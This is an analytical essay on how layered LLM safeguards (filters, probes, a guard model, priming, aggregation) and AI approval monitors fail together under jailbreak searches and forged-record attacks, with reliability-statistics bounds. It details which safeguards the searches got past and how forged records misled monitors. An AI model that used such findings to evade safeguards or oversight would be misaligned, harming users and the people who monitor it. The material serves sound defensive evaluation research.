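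Five of the safeguards can block a request outright: a filter for improbable-looking text, a filter for unusual tokens (the word fragments that models read), two probes that read the model's internal activity at an early and a middle layer, and a guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which checks both the request and the answer. The other two safeguards change how the model responds. A priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and a perturbation aggregator sends the model several slightly altered copies of the request and returns an answer typical of the majority of its responses. All the stacks were veto stacks.

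The main search recombined fluent prompts and kept those that got past the safeguard under attack and brought the model closest to complying. Each search against a safeguard started with the prompts from an earlier search against the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with independent random choices.

Afterwards, a grading model that had not been used in the searches judged whether each answer was harmful. An attack counts as a success only if the grader judged the answer harmful. A success differs from a miss because the model may still refuse a request that every safeguard has let through.

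The grading was imperfect. The grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader counted 167 of these as successful attacks. One of the researchers labeled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the graders' verdicts. Using those labels raised the success rate against each safeguard by at most 6 percentage points and didn't change the conclusions about pairs of safeguards.

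### From plain requests to searched ones

The table shows the results on Vicuna for the plain requests and for the prompts that the main search produced.

| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Searched prompts blocked | Plain requests that succeed | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7% | 74% |
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 0% | 7% | 72% |
| Unusual-token filter | 0% | 0% | 7% | 74% |
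| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 3% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 0% | 3% | 73% |
| Priming prompt | – | – | 3% | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | 3% | 65% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 0% | 3% |

With no safeguard, the search raised the success rate from 7% to 74% by finding wording that Vicuna would answer. The middle-layer probe went from blocking 89% of requests to blocking none. The highest score it gave any of 300 searched prompts was −10.5, far below its blocking threshold of −5.2. The guard model was the only safeguard that substantially reduced the searches' success.

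Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report how often the two probes both missed the same plain request, but the rate can't be higher than 11%, because the middle-layer probe missed only 11% of plain requests. On a shared set of 800 searched prompts, 770 (96%) got past both probes. Their joint miss rate was therefore at least 8.7 times as high on the searched prompts as on plain requests.

The increase in harmful answers was even larger. With either probe alone, about 3% of plain requests succeeded, and using both probes could only lower that rate. A search aimed at both together succeeded 75% of the time, about 25 times the rate for either probe alone. Success also rose more than tenfold with no safeguard present, so most of the increase came from Vicuna itself refusing less often.

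Pairs that include the guard model show no such rise under this search. The guard model's joint miss rate with the middle-layer probe can't exceed its own miss rate, which was 2% on plain requests and 1.75% (14 of 800) on the searched prompts.

### Three ways to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities: whether separate searches against two safeguards succeed on the same behaviors, whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards, and how often a search succeeds against the assembled stack (the assembled-stack residual).

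Testing two safeguards separately and testing them as a stack can give different results for the same behavior. Suppose a search against safeguard A finds one wording that works, and a search against safeguard B finds another. A stack of both may still stop the behavior, because each wording might fail against the other safeguard. Testing each wording on both safeguards would show whether either one gets past both. Even if neither does, a search aimed at the stack might find another wording that does.

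### The same behaviors

On Vicuna, the correlation (φ) between the successes of separate searches ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. These values look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared the three runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard. The average φ between those runs was 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, but by at most 0.026, which is much less than the spread of the three estimates behind the average (0.56 to 0.66). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the failures of any two of these safeguards are more strongly correlated than the results of two runs of the same search against an unprotected model.

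The Eckhardt–Lee model explains why runs with no safeguard agree so closely. Each run of the search corresponds to an independently written program, and each behavior has its own probability of success. Runs are correlated because some behaviors are much easier to elicit from Vicuna than others. With an average success rate of 74%, a φ of 0.62 means that these probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so some behaviors must succeed in nearly every run while others rarely succeed.

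Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the average φ between safeguards fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, after they adjusted for behavior difficulty, measured by how often each behavior succeeded with no safeguard. On Llama 2, the same adjustment lowered the average by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors on that model, and agreement between its runs with no safeguard ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. This baseline was too unstable to determine whether the association between any pair of safeguards exceeded it.

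If the safeguards failed independently, φ would be near zero, so a φ close to the baseline is not evidence of independence. It is also weak evidence about how the safeguards' weak points relate, because five of the six safeguards barely affected the search's success. Comparing two such safeguards is much like comparing two runs with no safeguard.

This baseline changes how to read the project's first results. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported φ from 0.30 to 0.75 across 15 pairs, all significantly above zero, but it ran each search only once and so couldn't measure how well repeated runs of the same search agreed. Alotaibi and Ahmed also mention a flaw in an earlier version of their work that allowed searches against different safeguards to share a stream of random numbers. If neither safeguard did anything, both searches would take the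 same path and their results would appear strongly correlated.

Separate searches can also differ in strength, which can make a safeguard appear to help attackers. On Llama 2, the search against the perturbation aggregator succeeded half the time, compared with 15% for the search against the unprotected model. Most of the difference arose because the aggregator search found better prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent those prompts to the unprotected model, 42% succeeded, so the 15% figure understated how vulnerable that model was.

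### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether two safeguards fail on the same input by trying 800 prompts on every safeguard. The prompts were the final results of eight searches, one against each of the seven safeguards and one against unprotected Vicuna. The correlation (φ) between the prompts' successes against two safeguards ranged from 0.016 to 1.000 across pairs.

The perfect correlation was between the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so with either one in place the attacker received the same answers Vicuna would have given without it. Each therefore also had a φ of 1.000 with the no-safeguard condition. These correlations come entirely from Vicuna complying with some prompts and refusing others. The φ between the two safeguards' misses is undefined because both missed every prompt.

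On these prompts, four of the seven safeguards were nearly indistinguishable from having no safeguard. Excluding the guard model, a search succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard it targeted, and its prompts succeeded 69.5% of the time against the others. The attacks transferred this well mainly because most of the safeguards had almost no effect, rather than because the same inputs were hard for all of them, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would suggest.

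A safeguard can also block many prompts without giving much protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but attack outcomes with the probe and with no safeguard had a φ correlation of 0.965, because nearly every prompt it blocked would have failed anyway. The unusual-token filter blocked 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded without it, so its φ was lower, at 0.520.

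### The assembled stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate a stack's residual by counting the behaviors on which every separate search succeeded. This estimate already reflects the correlation between the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacks on the assembled stacks.

| Stack | All separate searches succeed | Attacks on its best single safeguard succeed | Attacks on the assembled stack succeed |
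|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2, six safeguards without the guard model | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

Without the guard model, the full stack did worse on both language models than it would have if attacks succeeded independently against each safeguard. On Vicuna, multiplying the six separate attack success rates gives an estimate of about 14%, but the measured rate was 57.3%. The six safeguards together held attackers back somewhat more than the best one alone. However, none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked on Vicuna did better than its stronger member.

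The comparison for all seven safeguards is uninformative because too few attacks succeed. The guard model stops almost every attempt in this search, so every estimate is close to zero.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimate and the assembled stack to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the searches could produce a gap just as large. If two safeguards did nothing, a search against the pair would succeed 74% of the time, as it does against unprotected Vicuna. Two separate runs with a φ of 0.62 would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviors, because each run misses some behaviors by chance. The gap would be 7 points without any interaction, about the same as the 7 to 9 points measured for the four pairs. With six such runs, and assuming that success rates across behaviors follow a beta distribution, all six would succeed on about 56%, a gap of 18 points, compared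 with the 10 points measured for the six-safeguard stack.

The estimate is therefore too optimistic whenever the searches are unreliable, whether or not the safeguards interact. It can also be too pessimistic. In the project's first results, Alotaibi and colleagues estimated that a six-safeguard stack would let through 19% of behaviors, but their search against the assembled stack found no prompt that got past all six safeguards for any of the 100 behaviors. They took this as evidence that far fewer prompts can beat all six safeguards than the estimate assumes, and that layering had worked well in this case. They added that one search can't prove that no such prompt exists.

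In the later experiment, the same six kinds of safeguard let through 57.3% of attacks. One difference was the calibration. The unusual-token filter had held attack success to 35% when its threshold was set using the harmless half of the test set, but it stopped almost nothing when the threshold was set on unrelated instructions. A reported result of zero successful attacks can depend on this kind of calibration choice.

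### What the stack refused

The seven-safeguard stack on Vicuna let through only 2.3% of attacks, but it also refused 83 of the 100 matched harmless requests, compared with 8 for Vicuna without any safeguards. On a separate set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the stack refused 398 of 400.

Tests of the individual safeguards would not have revealed the problem. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the matched harmless requests between them. The assembled stack refused all of those and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. No search was involved, so search luck can't explain the extra refusals, and they are good evidence that the safeguards interact. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model sees, which alters the internal activity that the probes read.

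The matched requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the 83% refusal rate does not apply to ordinary use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but Vicuna with this probe refused 26% of the matched harmless requests. A low attack success rate means little if the same stack refuses most harmless requests on similar subjects.

### A different search

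Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attacks with another kind of search, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its request. This search tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behavior, compared with 720 in the main search. As one would expect with fewer prompts, it did much worse than the main search against unprotected Vicuna, succeeding 22% of the time.

The rewriting search succeeded against the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the main search. The guard model tended to classify the main search's prompts as attempts to get around safeguards, and more often classified the rewritten requests as harmless. Across the three runs, 55 attempts got past the guard model only with the rewriting search, and 6 only with the main search.

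The two searches would lead a developer to choose different safeguards. Judging by the main search, the guard model is by far the best and the priming prompt is useless. Against the rewriting search, the priming prompt cut the success rate from 22% to 7%, while the guard model cut it only to 19%. Searches against a safeguard had a head start, so both safeguards may be somewhat better than these figures. Which safeguard is weak depends on the attack, as with the complementary safeguards in the invented examples. A test that used only one search method would have missed this, however large its budget.

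Yet the results for pairs of safeguards were similar under both searches. With the rewriting search, φ between any two of the six safeguards other than the guard model was at most 0.33, compared with an average of 0.30 between runs with no safeguard. Only one pair exceeded that average. A developer looking only at φ would have missed the sixfold rise in the guard model's failure rate.

### Hard behaviors and hard inputs

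The reliability models predict that joint failure rises when attackers concentrate on hard inputs. The results on Vicuna fit that prediction, but the attackers in this experiment could only change the wording of requests. Every search covered the same 100 behaviors with equal weight, so no attacker could gain by picking the behaviors that were easiest to elicit. Changing the wording corresponds to disguising a request so that it moves from an easy class of input to a hard one.

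Real attackers can often do both. The six-safeguard stack on Llama 2 let through 6.3% of attempts, or about six of the 100 behaviors in each run, which is enough for an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the 100.

Behavior difficulty, as Alotaibi and Ahmed use it, describes how readily a search can get a harmful answer out of the unprotected model. It doesn't measure θ(x), which is how often safeguards miss one exact input. The middle-layer probe caught 89 of the behaviors in their plain wording and none of the searched versions, so the same behavior can produce inputs that are easy or hard to catch. The 71% is therefore not the share of joint misses that θ explains. The study couldn't estimate θ because it had only one probe at each layer.

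The two safeguards that missed all 800 shared prompts are a real example of the theory's extreme case, in which safeguards provide no protection yet miss together no more often than they would if their misses were independent.

The experiment doesn't show whether safeguards trained on separately labeled data would have held up better, because its two probes, the closest it has to a pair of trained classifiers, learned from the same pool of labeled examples. The probes also differ greatly in quality. The early-layer probe scored a harmful request above a harmless one only 64% of the time, but it told two collections of harmless text apart 87% of the time. It seems to detect topics more than harm, and better labels might not fix that.

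The method also becomes less useful as safeguards improve. Against the guard model, each run of the main search on Vicuna succeeded on about three behaviors, so one or two different results could change φ substantially. On Llama 2, the three comparisons between runs against the guard model gave φ values of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. The full stack on that model let through none of 300 attempts, so there were no successes to correlate. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this an open problem. A company with strong safeguards would need an attack that sometimes succeeds before it could learn which safeguards fail together.

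### Comparing attacked and unattacked stacks

The difference between Yang's 5.2% and Alotaibi and Ahmed's 57.3% can't be read as the effect of an attacker. Yang's figure is the share of demands that two judges both missed with no attacker present, but the two studies also tested different safeguards on different material. Yang counted approvals of dangerous actions, while Alotaibi and Ahmed counted harmful answers.

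The correlations, by contrast, look similar. Yang's pairs of judges had φ values from 0.33 to 0.60 under the strict scoring, which Yang remarks is close to the range in the project's first results. This similarity doesn't show that attackers leave correlation unchanged. Runs with no safeguard produced a φ of 0.62 on Vicuna, so values of this size can arise without the safeguards sharing a weak point. Similar correlations can also occur with very different amounts of joint failure, as in the example with easy, medium and hard inputs.

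*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested the same twelve monitors with and without an attack. Each monitor used one of four small open models to check an AI agent's proposed payments against an invoice, the company's vendor record or the vendor's web portal. None of the monitors approved any of 20 plain frauds. When an attacker forged one of the records, the monitors that relied on it approved frauds together, even though they used different models.

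Errors without an attacker barely predicted which monitors would fail together under attack. Across the 66 possible pairs, the rank correlation between errors without an attacker and joint failures under attack was 0.135 in the first round of tests and −0.113 in the second (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Whether two monitors read the same record was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.746 and 0.698.

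This evidence is more direct than any comparison of Yang's figures with Alotaibi and Ahmed's, but it is limited. The monitors caught all the plain frauds in the initial check, so their errors without an attack were mostly false alarms on good payments, and there may have been no ordinary misses to base a prediction on. Twenty frauds are also too few to show that misses are rare, because a monitor that missed one fraud in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

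Part of the pattern also follows from the experiment's design, because a forged invoice can mislead only the monitors that read it, and the attacker could forge only one record at a time. The experiment found that the same forgery generally misled different models, which the design did not guarantee. Zanolini also tested current large models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Under the same attacks, these two approved a fraud only when the attacker had replaced the record they were reading with a false one, and then they approved it every time.

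## What can miss rates from ordinary traffic tell us about attacks?

Developers usually have far more data on ordinary harmful requests than on attacks. Zanolini's monitors missed too few ordinary harmful requests to show whether such misses predict failures under attack. More generally, the arithmetic of usage profiles shows that ordinary miss rates limit miss rates under attack only to the extent that the developer can limit how much attackers' inputs differ from ordinary ones.

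### What a clean test leaves open

In the example with easy, medium and hard inputs, a pair of safeguards that matches the averages would jointly miss 0.041% of ordinary demands and 36% of hard ones. If a developer tests this pair on 1,000 ordinary harmful requests, the chance of seeing no joint miss is (1 − 0.00041)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 66%, even though the pair lets through 36% of hard inputs.

A test set of this size contains one hard input on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. Of the sets that produce no misses, just over half contain no hard inputs.

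*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency's suppliers, gives a milder example. One kind of input makes up 1% of use and causes a failure 10% of the time, while everything else works. If a thousand tests match the proportions in use, ten are of that kind, and there is a 35% chance that all ten pass.

A clean test record puts an upper limit on the ordinary miss rate. If the true joint miss rate is q, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, so after n tests with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. A thousand clean tests support a limit of 0.3%, about seven times the pair's actual rate.

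Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass that test 59% of the time. Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If there are 25 prompts per template and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, according to the usual correction, which Kaur treats as approximate.

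The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every miss. If they notice only half the joint misses, a clean record supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. The limit fails altogether if the reviewers, or the model that labels the results for them, have the same blind spots as the safeguards. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing that allows for imperfect automatic labels, provided every true failure has some minimum chance of a reliable check.

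### From the ordinary rate to the attack rate

Let W be the largest density ratio, meaning that no input is more than W times likelier under attack than in ordinary use. The joint miss rate under attack is E[wθ²], and w is never more than W, so

P(both miss under Q′) = E[wθ²] ≤ W × E[θ²]

The joint miss rate under attack is at most W times the ordinary joint miss rate. The same argument works for one particular pair of safeguards if we replace θ² with 1 on the inputs that both miss and 0 elsewhere. In the example, an attacker who sends only hard inputs has W = 1,000, so the limit is 0.41, while the actual rate is 0.36. The gap would be larger if more of the ordinary joint misses were on easy and medium inputs.

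A developer whose only evidence about the ordinary miss rate is a test with no misses in n inputs can combine this bound with the rule of three. The upper limit on the attack miss rate is then 3W/n.

| Clean ordinary tests | Limit on ordinary rate | Limit under attack, W = 10 | W = 1,000 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | none | none |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | none |
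| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | none |

"None" means that the formula gives a value above 1, which doesn't limit a probability. With W = 1,000, a thousand clean tests give no limit, and a million give a limit of 0.003. The pair in the example would never reach a million clean tests, since it would produce about 400 joint misses in a million ordinary demands.

With W = 1,000, a developer needs 300,000 clean ordinary tests to bring the limit under attack down to 1%. Only about 300 of those tests would use hard inputs, and by the rule of three, 300 clean tests on hard inputs alone give the same limit. A developer who can recognize hard inputs would therefore do better to test on them directly. For this pair, ten hard inputs would reveal at least one joint miss 99% of the time.

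The low ordinary rates in the table are also hard to trust. Littlewood and Strigini point out that small errors in the test profile do little damage to a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 but would seriously undermine a claim of 1 in a million. A developer who wants to apply ordinary results to attacks with a large W has to rely on claims like the second.

### Why attackers don't respect a maximum ratio

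*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes a limit on the density ratio as a common assumption in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the ratio is known for every input. These assumptions can be reasonable when, for example, a hospital's patients become older, because someone can count the patients.

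The ratio of 1,000 applies to an attacker who picks hard inputs at random. If the hard class contains a million equally likely wordings, and the attacker finds one that works and repeats it, the ratio for that wording is a billion. Any particular long message is so improbable in ordinary traffic that an attacker who repeats it makes W extremely large.

No finite W exists for inputs that never occur in ordinary traffic. Kaur makes this point without a formula, noting that all the harmful behavior could be on inputs that the tests almost never sample and that users almost always send. A clean test on one distribution therefore puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless some assumption links the two.

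A developer can separate out the inputs that have no ratio. If a share u of attacks uses inputs absent from ordinary traffic, and W limits the ratio for all other inputs, the joint miss rate under attack is at most

u + W × (ordinary joint miss rate)

If one attack in five uses a format that ordinary users never send, no amount of clean ordinary traffic can bring this limit below 20%.

Even in ordinary traffic, unseen kinds of failure can remain common for a long time. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed about 3,000 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind.

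A clean test record is even less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying, including with ordinary requests. A thousand tests without a joint miss are consistent with a joint miss rate of up to 0.003 per request. At that rate, an attacker who sends a thousand ordinary requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents attempting dangerous multi-stage tasks. Suppose an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record is enough for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the paper's "transport assumption"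 that the agent's chance of passing a stage is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this assumption, and an attacker who learns from each blocked request would violate the corresponding assumption about safeguards.

### How reliability engineers handle a changed profile

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, lets engineers derive an upper limit on a system's failure rate from tests without failures if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the demands in operation. For Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the protection computer to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers have also worked out how much of such a claim still holds when the distribution changes.

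*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) starts with the faults that testing misses. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per run, the chance that it causes no failure in T tests and then causes one on the next run is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This chance is small when λ is large, because testing would probably have exposed the fault, and when λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It never exceeds 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore fails on the next run with probability at most N/(eT).

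When users change, Bishop multiplies each fault's contribution by how much more often the program now runs the code containing it. Since nobody knows where the faults are, the calculation averages over all the code, assuming every line is equally likely to be faulty. In a program with two branches of equal length, the failure limit rises by a factor of 17 if testing sends 99% of runs down one branch and users then split evenly. It doesn't rise if testing splits evenly and users then favor one branch 99 to 1, because the reduced risk in one branch cancels the extra risk in the other. Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if it runs each branch in proportion to the amount of code that depends on it. Loops and shared subroutines make perfect fairness unlikely in real programs.

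Bishop applied the theory to a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Tests that concentrated on central input values left some of the code for extreme values unused. Moving from those tests to a profile full of extreme values raised the calculated limit on the failure rate by a factor of 346, and the theory's maximum for any profile was a factor of 1,059. With tests spread evenly over the input range, the factors were only 1.2 and 6.6. Bishop also activated twelve known faults one at a time, and the failure rates calculated from them stayed within the predicted limits.

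Bishop's scaling assumes that a fault's failure rate rises only in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop notes that this is wrong if failure-causing values become more common while the code runs as often as before, and attackers look for those values. Counting how often code runs would also help little with a trained classifier, which typically performs the same operations on easy and hard inputs. The useful lesson for safeguards is that the least-tested cases dominate the risk when the mix of inputs changes. Bishop still thought that fair tests could supplement realistic ones but not replace them.

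Bishop and Povyakalo work with classes of demand instead of pieces of code, which suits safeguards better. Let nᵢ be the number of clean tests in class i and pᵢ the share of real demands in that class. At 95% confidence, the failure probability is at most about

3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

When tests find no failures, the worst case consistent with that result is that all the failures are in the class of inputs with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, so that class sets the upper limit on the failure rate.

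In the earlier example, one class grew from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, but only six of the 3,000 clean tests were in that class. The change raises the limit from 0.001 to 0.051, as if there had been only 59 tests. (An exact calculation gives 0.040.) Running 300 extra tests in the rare class would have kept the limit at about 0.002. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, it would have stayed at 0.001 even if any class had grown by up to ten percentage points.

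This method can be adapted to attackers who control the mix of classes. Such an attacker can put every demand in a single class, so pᵢ could be 1 for any class, and the limit becomes 3 divided by the number of tests in the least-tested class. If a stack passes 300 tests in every class, its joint miss rate is below 1% for any mix of those classes, and the developer needs no density ratio. With fifty classes, that takes 15,000 tests. But like Littlewood and Strigini's calculations by type of attack, this method fails against an attacker who picks out the weak inputs within a class. It also doesn't cover inputs outside all the classes.

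A recent method for self-driving cars relies heavily on an assumption that links old evidence to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines clean driving scenarios from an old setting with those from a new one. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting alone give 84.4% confidence that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises this to about 90%, and the gain levels off at a value set largely by prior assumptions. One of those assumptions rests on adverse scenarios being rarer in the new setting (9%, compared with 14% in the old one). Attackers make adverse inputs more common, so a developer couldn't justify the assumption in the same way.

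### Limits that hold for every profile

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, leave the profile completely open and limit the difficulty of the inputs instead. Suppose no input has a difficulty above θ(hi). Then θ² is at most θ(hi) × θ for every input, and averaging over any profile gives

P(both miss) ≤ θ(hi) × P(one misses)

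In the running example, θ(hi) is 0.6. Whatever the mix of inputs, a second safeguard therefore catches at least 40% of the inputs the first one misses, on average, and both safeguards miss at most 36% of all inputs. If θ(hi) is unknown, it could be 1, and the second safeguard might add nothing.

Bishop and Strigini also consider what follows from knowing only the ratio k between the highest and lowest difficulty. Except when single miss rates are high, which calls for a different formula,

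P(both miss) ≤ (k + 1)²/4k × P(one misses)²

For one simple task that about 3,000 people had programmed, the hardest inputs were only 2.25 times as hard as the easiest. Two such programs would fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts, under any profile. In the running example this ratio, k, is 600, and joint failures could be 150 times as frequent as independence predicts. Very easy inputs raise this limit, because joint failure departs most from independence when very easy and very hard inputs are mixed.

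These limits hold for any mix of inputs, including inputs nobody has sent before, as long as θ(hi) covers them too. Like other averages over possible pairs, they don't hold against an attacker who has adapted to one deployed pair.

The main obstacle is finding θ(hi). Bishop and Strigini suggest using the probability that a program contains any fault, since the probability of failing on a particular input can't be higher than that. This value may be well below 1 for simple control logic. But almost every safeguard misses something, so for safeguards it would be close to 1, and the limit would rule out almost nothing.

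Bishop and Strigini also tried estimating difficulty from a program's size and the typical number of faults in programs of that size, using records from 96 industrial control programs. For a real safety system with two separately designed halves, each assumed to fail on 1 demand in 100, they calculated that both would fail on at most 2.5 to 3.8 demands in 10,000. If the halves failed independently, both would fail on 1 in 10,000. Bishop and Strigini describe these estimation methods as very preliminary. Ordinary traffic can't replace them, because the hardest inputs may never appear in it.

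### From attacks back to ordinary use

Conversely, a developer can use a red team's results to estimate risk in ordinary use if the developer knows how likely the red team was to choose each input. The developer weights each joint miss by the input's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs from the running example, of which half are hard, 40% medium and 10% easy. They can expect about 180 joint misses on hard inputs, one on a medium input and none on easy ones, for a raw rate of 18%. A miss on a hard input gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a miss on a medium input gets 0.019/0.4 = 0.0475. The estimate for ordinary use is

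(180 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.0475) / 1,000 = 0.00041

which is correct. It's also far more precise than testing on ordinary demands, where about 33,000 tests would be needed for the same accuracy.

The method is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it on small models for outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which are too rare for ordinary sampling to find on a limited budget. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) collects answers from a model that is more likely to be harmful and uses them to estimate how often the target model would answer a particular query harmfully. A developer would still need to know how often people send that query.

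In both cases, researchers choose the sampling distribution and can calculate the weights. A red team that rewords a request until something works has no known sampling distribution. If its report lists 180 successful prompts but omits either the failed ones or how the testers came to try them, nobody can calculate an ordinary miss rate from the list. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty with stress tests of software. Deliberately difficult tests make an estimate more conservative, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing how much more likely the tests make a failure. They also warned that choosing tests based on a mistaken hunch about where failures lie can do more harm than good.

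Inputs that red teams rarely test can have very large weights. In the example, an easy input has a weight of 9.8, so a single joint miss on one would raise the estimate from 0.0004 to 0.01. If the testers had never sent easy inputs, they would have learned nothing about 98% of ordinary demands. Li and colleagues suggest drawing a fixed share of the tests from the ordinary profile. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, however the testers choose the rest.

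### Blended rates

Live traffic mixes ordinary misuse with attacks. If a is the attackers' share of demands, the overall joint miss rate is

a × (rate under attack) + (1 − a) × (ordinary rate)

When a is small, we can learn almost nothing about attacks from the overall miss rate. Suppose attackers send 1 in every 10,000 demands, and all of theirs are hard. In the running example, the overall rate is then 0.00044, compared with 0.00041 without attackers, a difference few monitoring systems could detect.

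Now suppose the attackers switch to a format that ordinary users never send, and 36% of their requests still get past both safeguards. The developer then retrains both safeguards on ordinary requests. The joint miss rate on ordinary requests falls by half, but the attackers' success rate doubles to 72%. The two rates can move in opposite directions because ordinary traffic contains nothing in the attackers' format.

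| | Ordinary rate | Rate under attack | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.00041 | 0.36 | 0.00044 |
| After retraining | 0.00020 | 0.72 | 0.00028 |

The overall rate drops by 38%, and the change would look like an improvement in a safety report that gave only this number. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of miss does, and a successful attacker may be much more dangerous than an ordinary user whose request happened to get through.

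Littlewood and Strigini discuss averages of this kind for software used at several sites. A company can use an average failure rate to predict its total losses across all its sites, but they consider the average useless for a safety system in a dangerous plant that needs its own license. Similarly, an overall miss rate helps predict how many harmful requests will get through, but not whether the safeguards can withstand an attacker.

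A blended rate, unlike a rate from purely ordinary traffic, puts an upper limit on the miss rate under attack. The attackers' misses are part of the total, so the rate under attack can't exceed the overall rate divided by a, the attackers' share of demands. If attackers send 1% of demands and the overall joint miss rate is 1 in 100,000, attackers get past both safeguards at most once in 1,000 tries. This holds even for inputs that ordinary users never send, because the data include the attackers' traffic. But the calculation requires a reliable minimum for the attackers' share and a way to find the misses, and skilled attackers try to make both difficult. The limit also applies only to attacks that have already happened. With 1 attack in 10,000 demands, as in the table, the limit is above 1 and is no help.

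### What ordinary data are good for

Ordinary traffic is well suited to measuring false alarms. Most requests are harmless, so the samples are large, and reviewers need to examine only the blocked requests. If a stack wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a sample of 100,000 requests is enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.06 percentage points.

Accidental and casual misuse also follows the ordinary profile, and there is good evidence that ordinary traffic can predict everyday problems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. When the rate of a type of forbidden content later changed by at least half, their method had correctly predicted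 the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave were right only 54% of the time, so difficult test cases can be a poor guide to ordinary use as well.

The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but one was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was about as accurate overall. The study measured misbehavior by models rather than misses by safeguards. Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

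Ordinary data can reveal drift, a gradual change in what people send or in how the safeguards respond. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often changed more from week to week during one model's deployment than when a new model replaced it. A developer who measured miss rates only at release would overlook such changes. Regular measurements by type of demand can also show that a formerly rare type has become common, which is a reason to test it more.

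A joint miss in ordinary traffic is much more informative about attacks than a clean record. It shows that the safeguards share at least one weak spot, and an attacker who finds the same input can use it again. Because attackers can also send whatever ordinary users send, the ordinary joint miss rate is a lower bound on the best available attack's success rate per try, even when the data give no useful upper bound.

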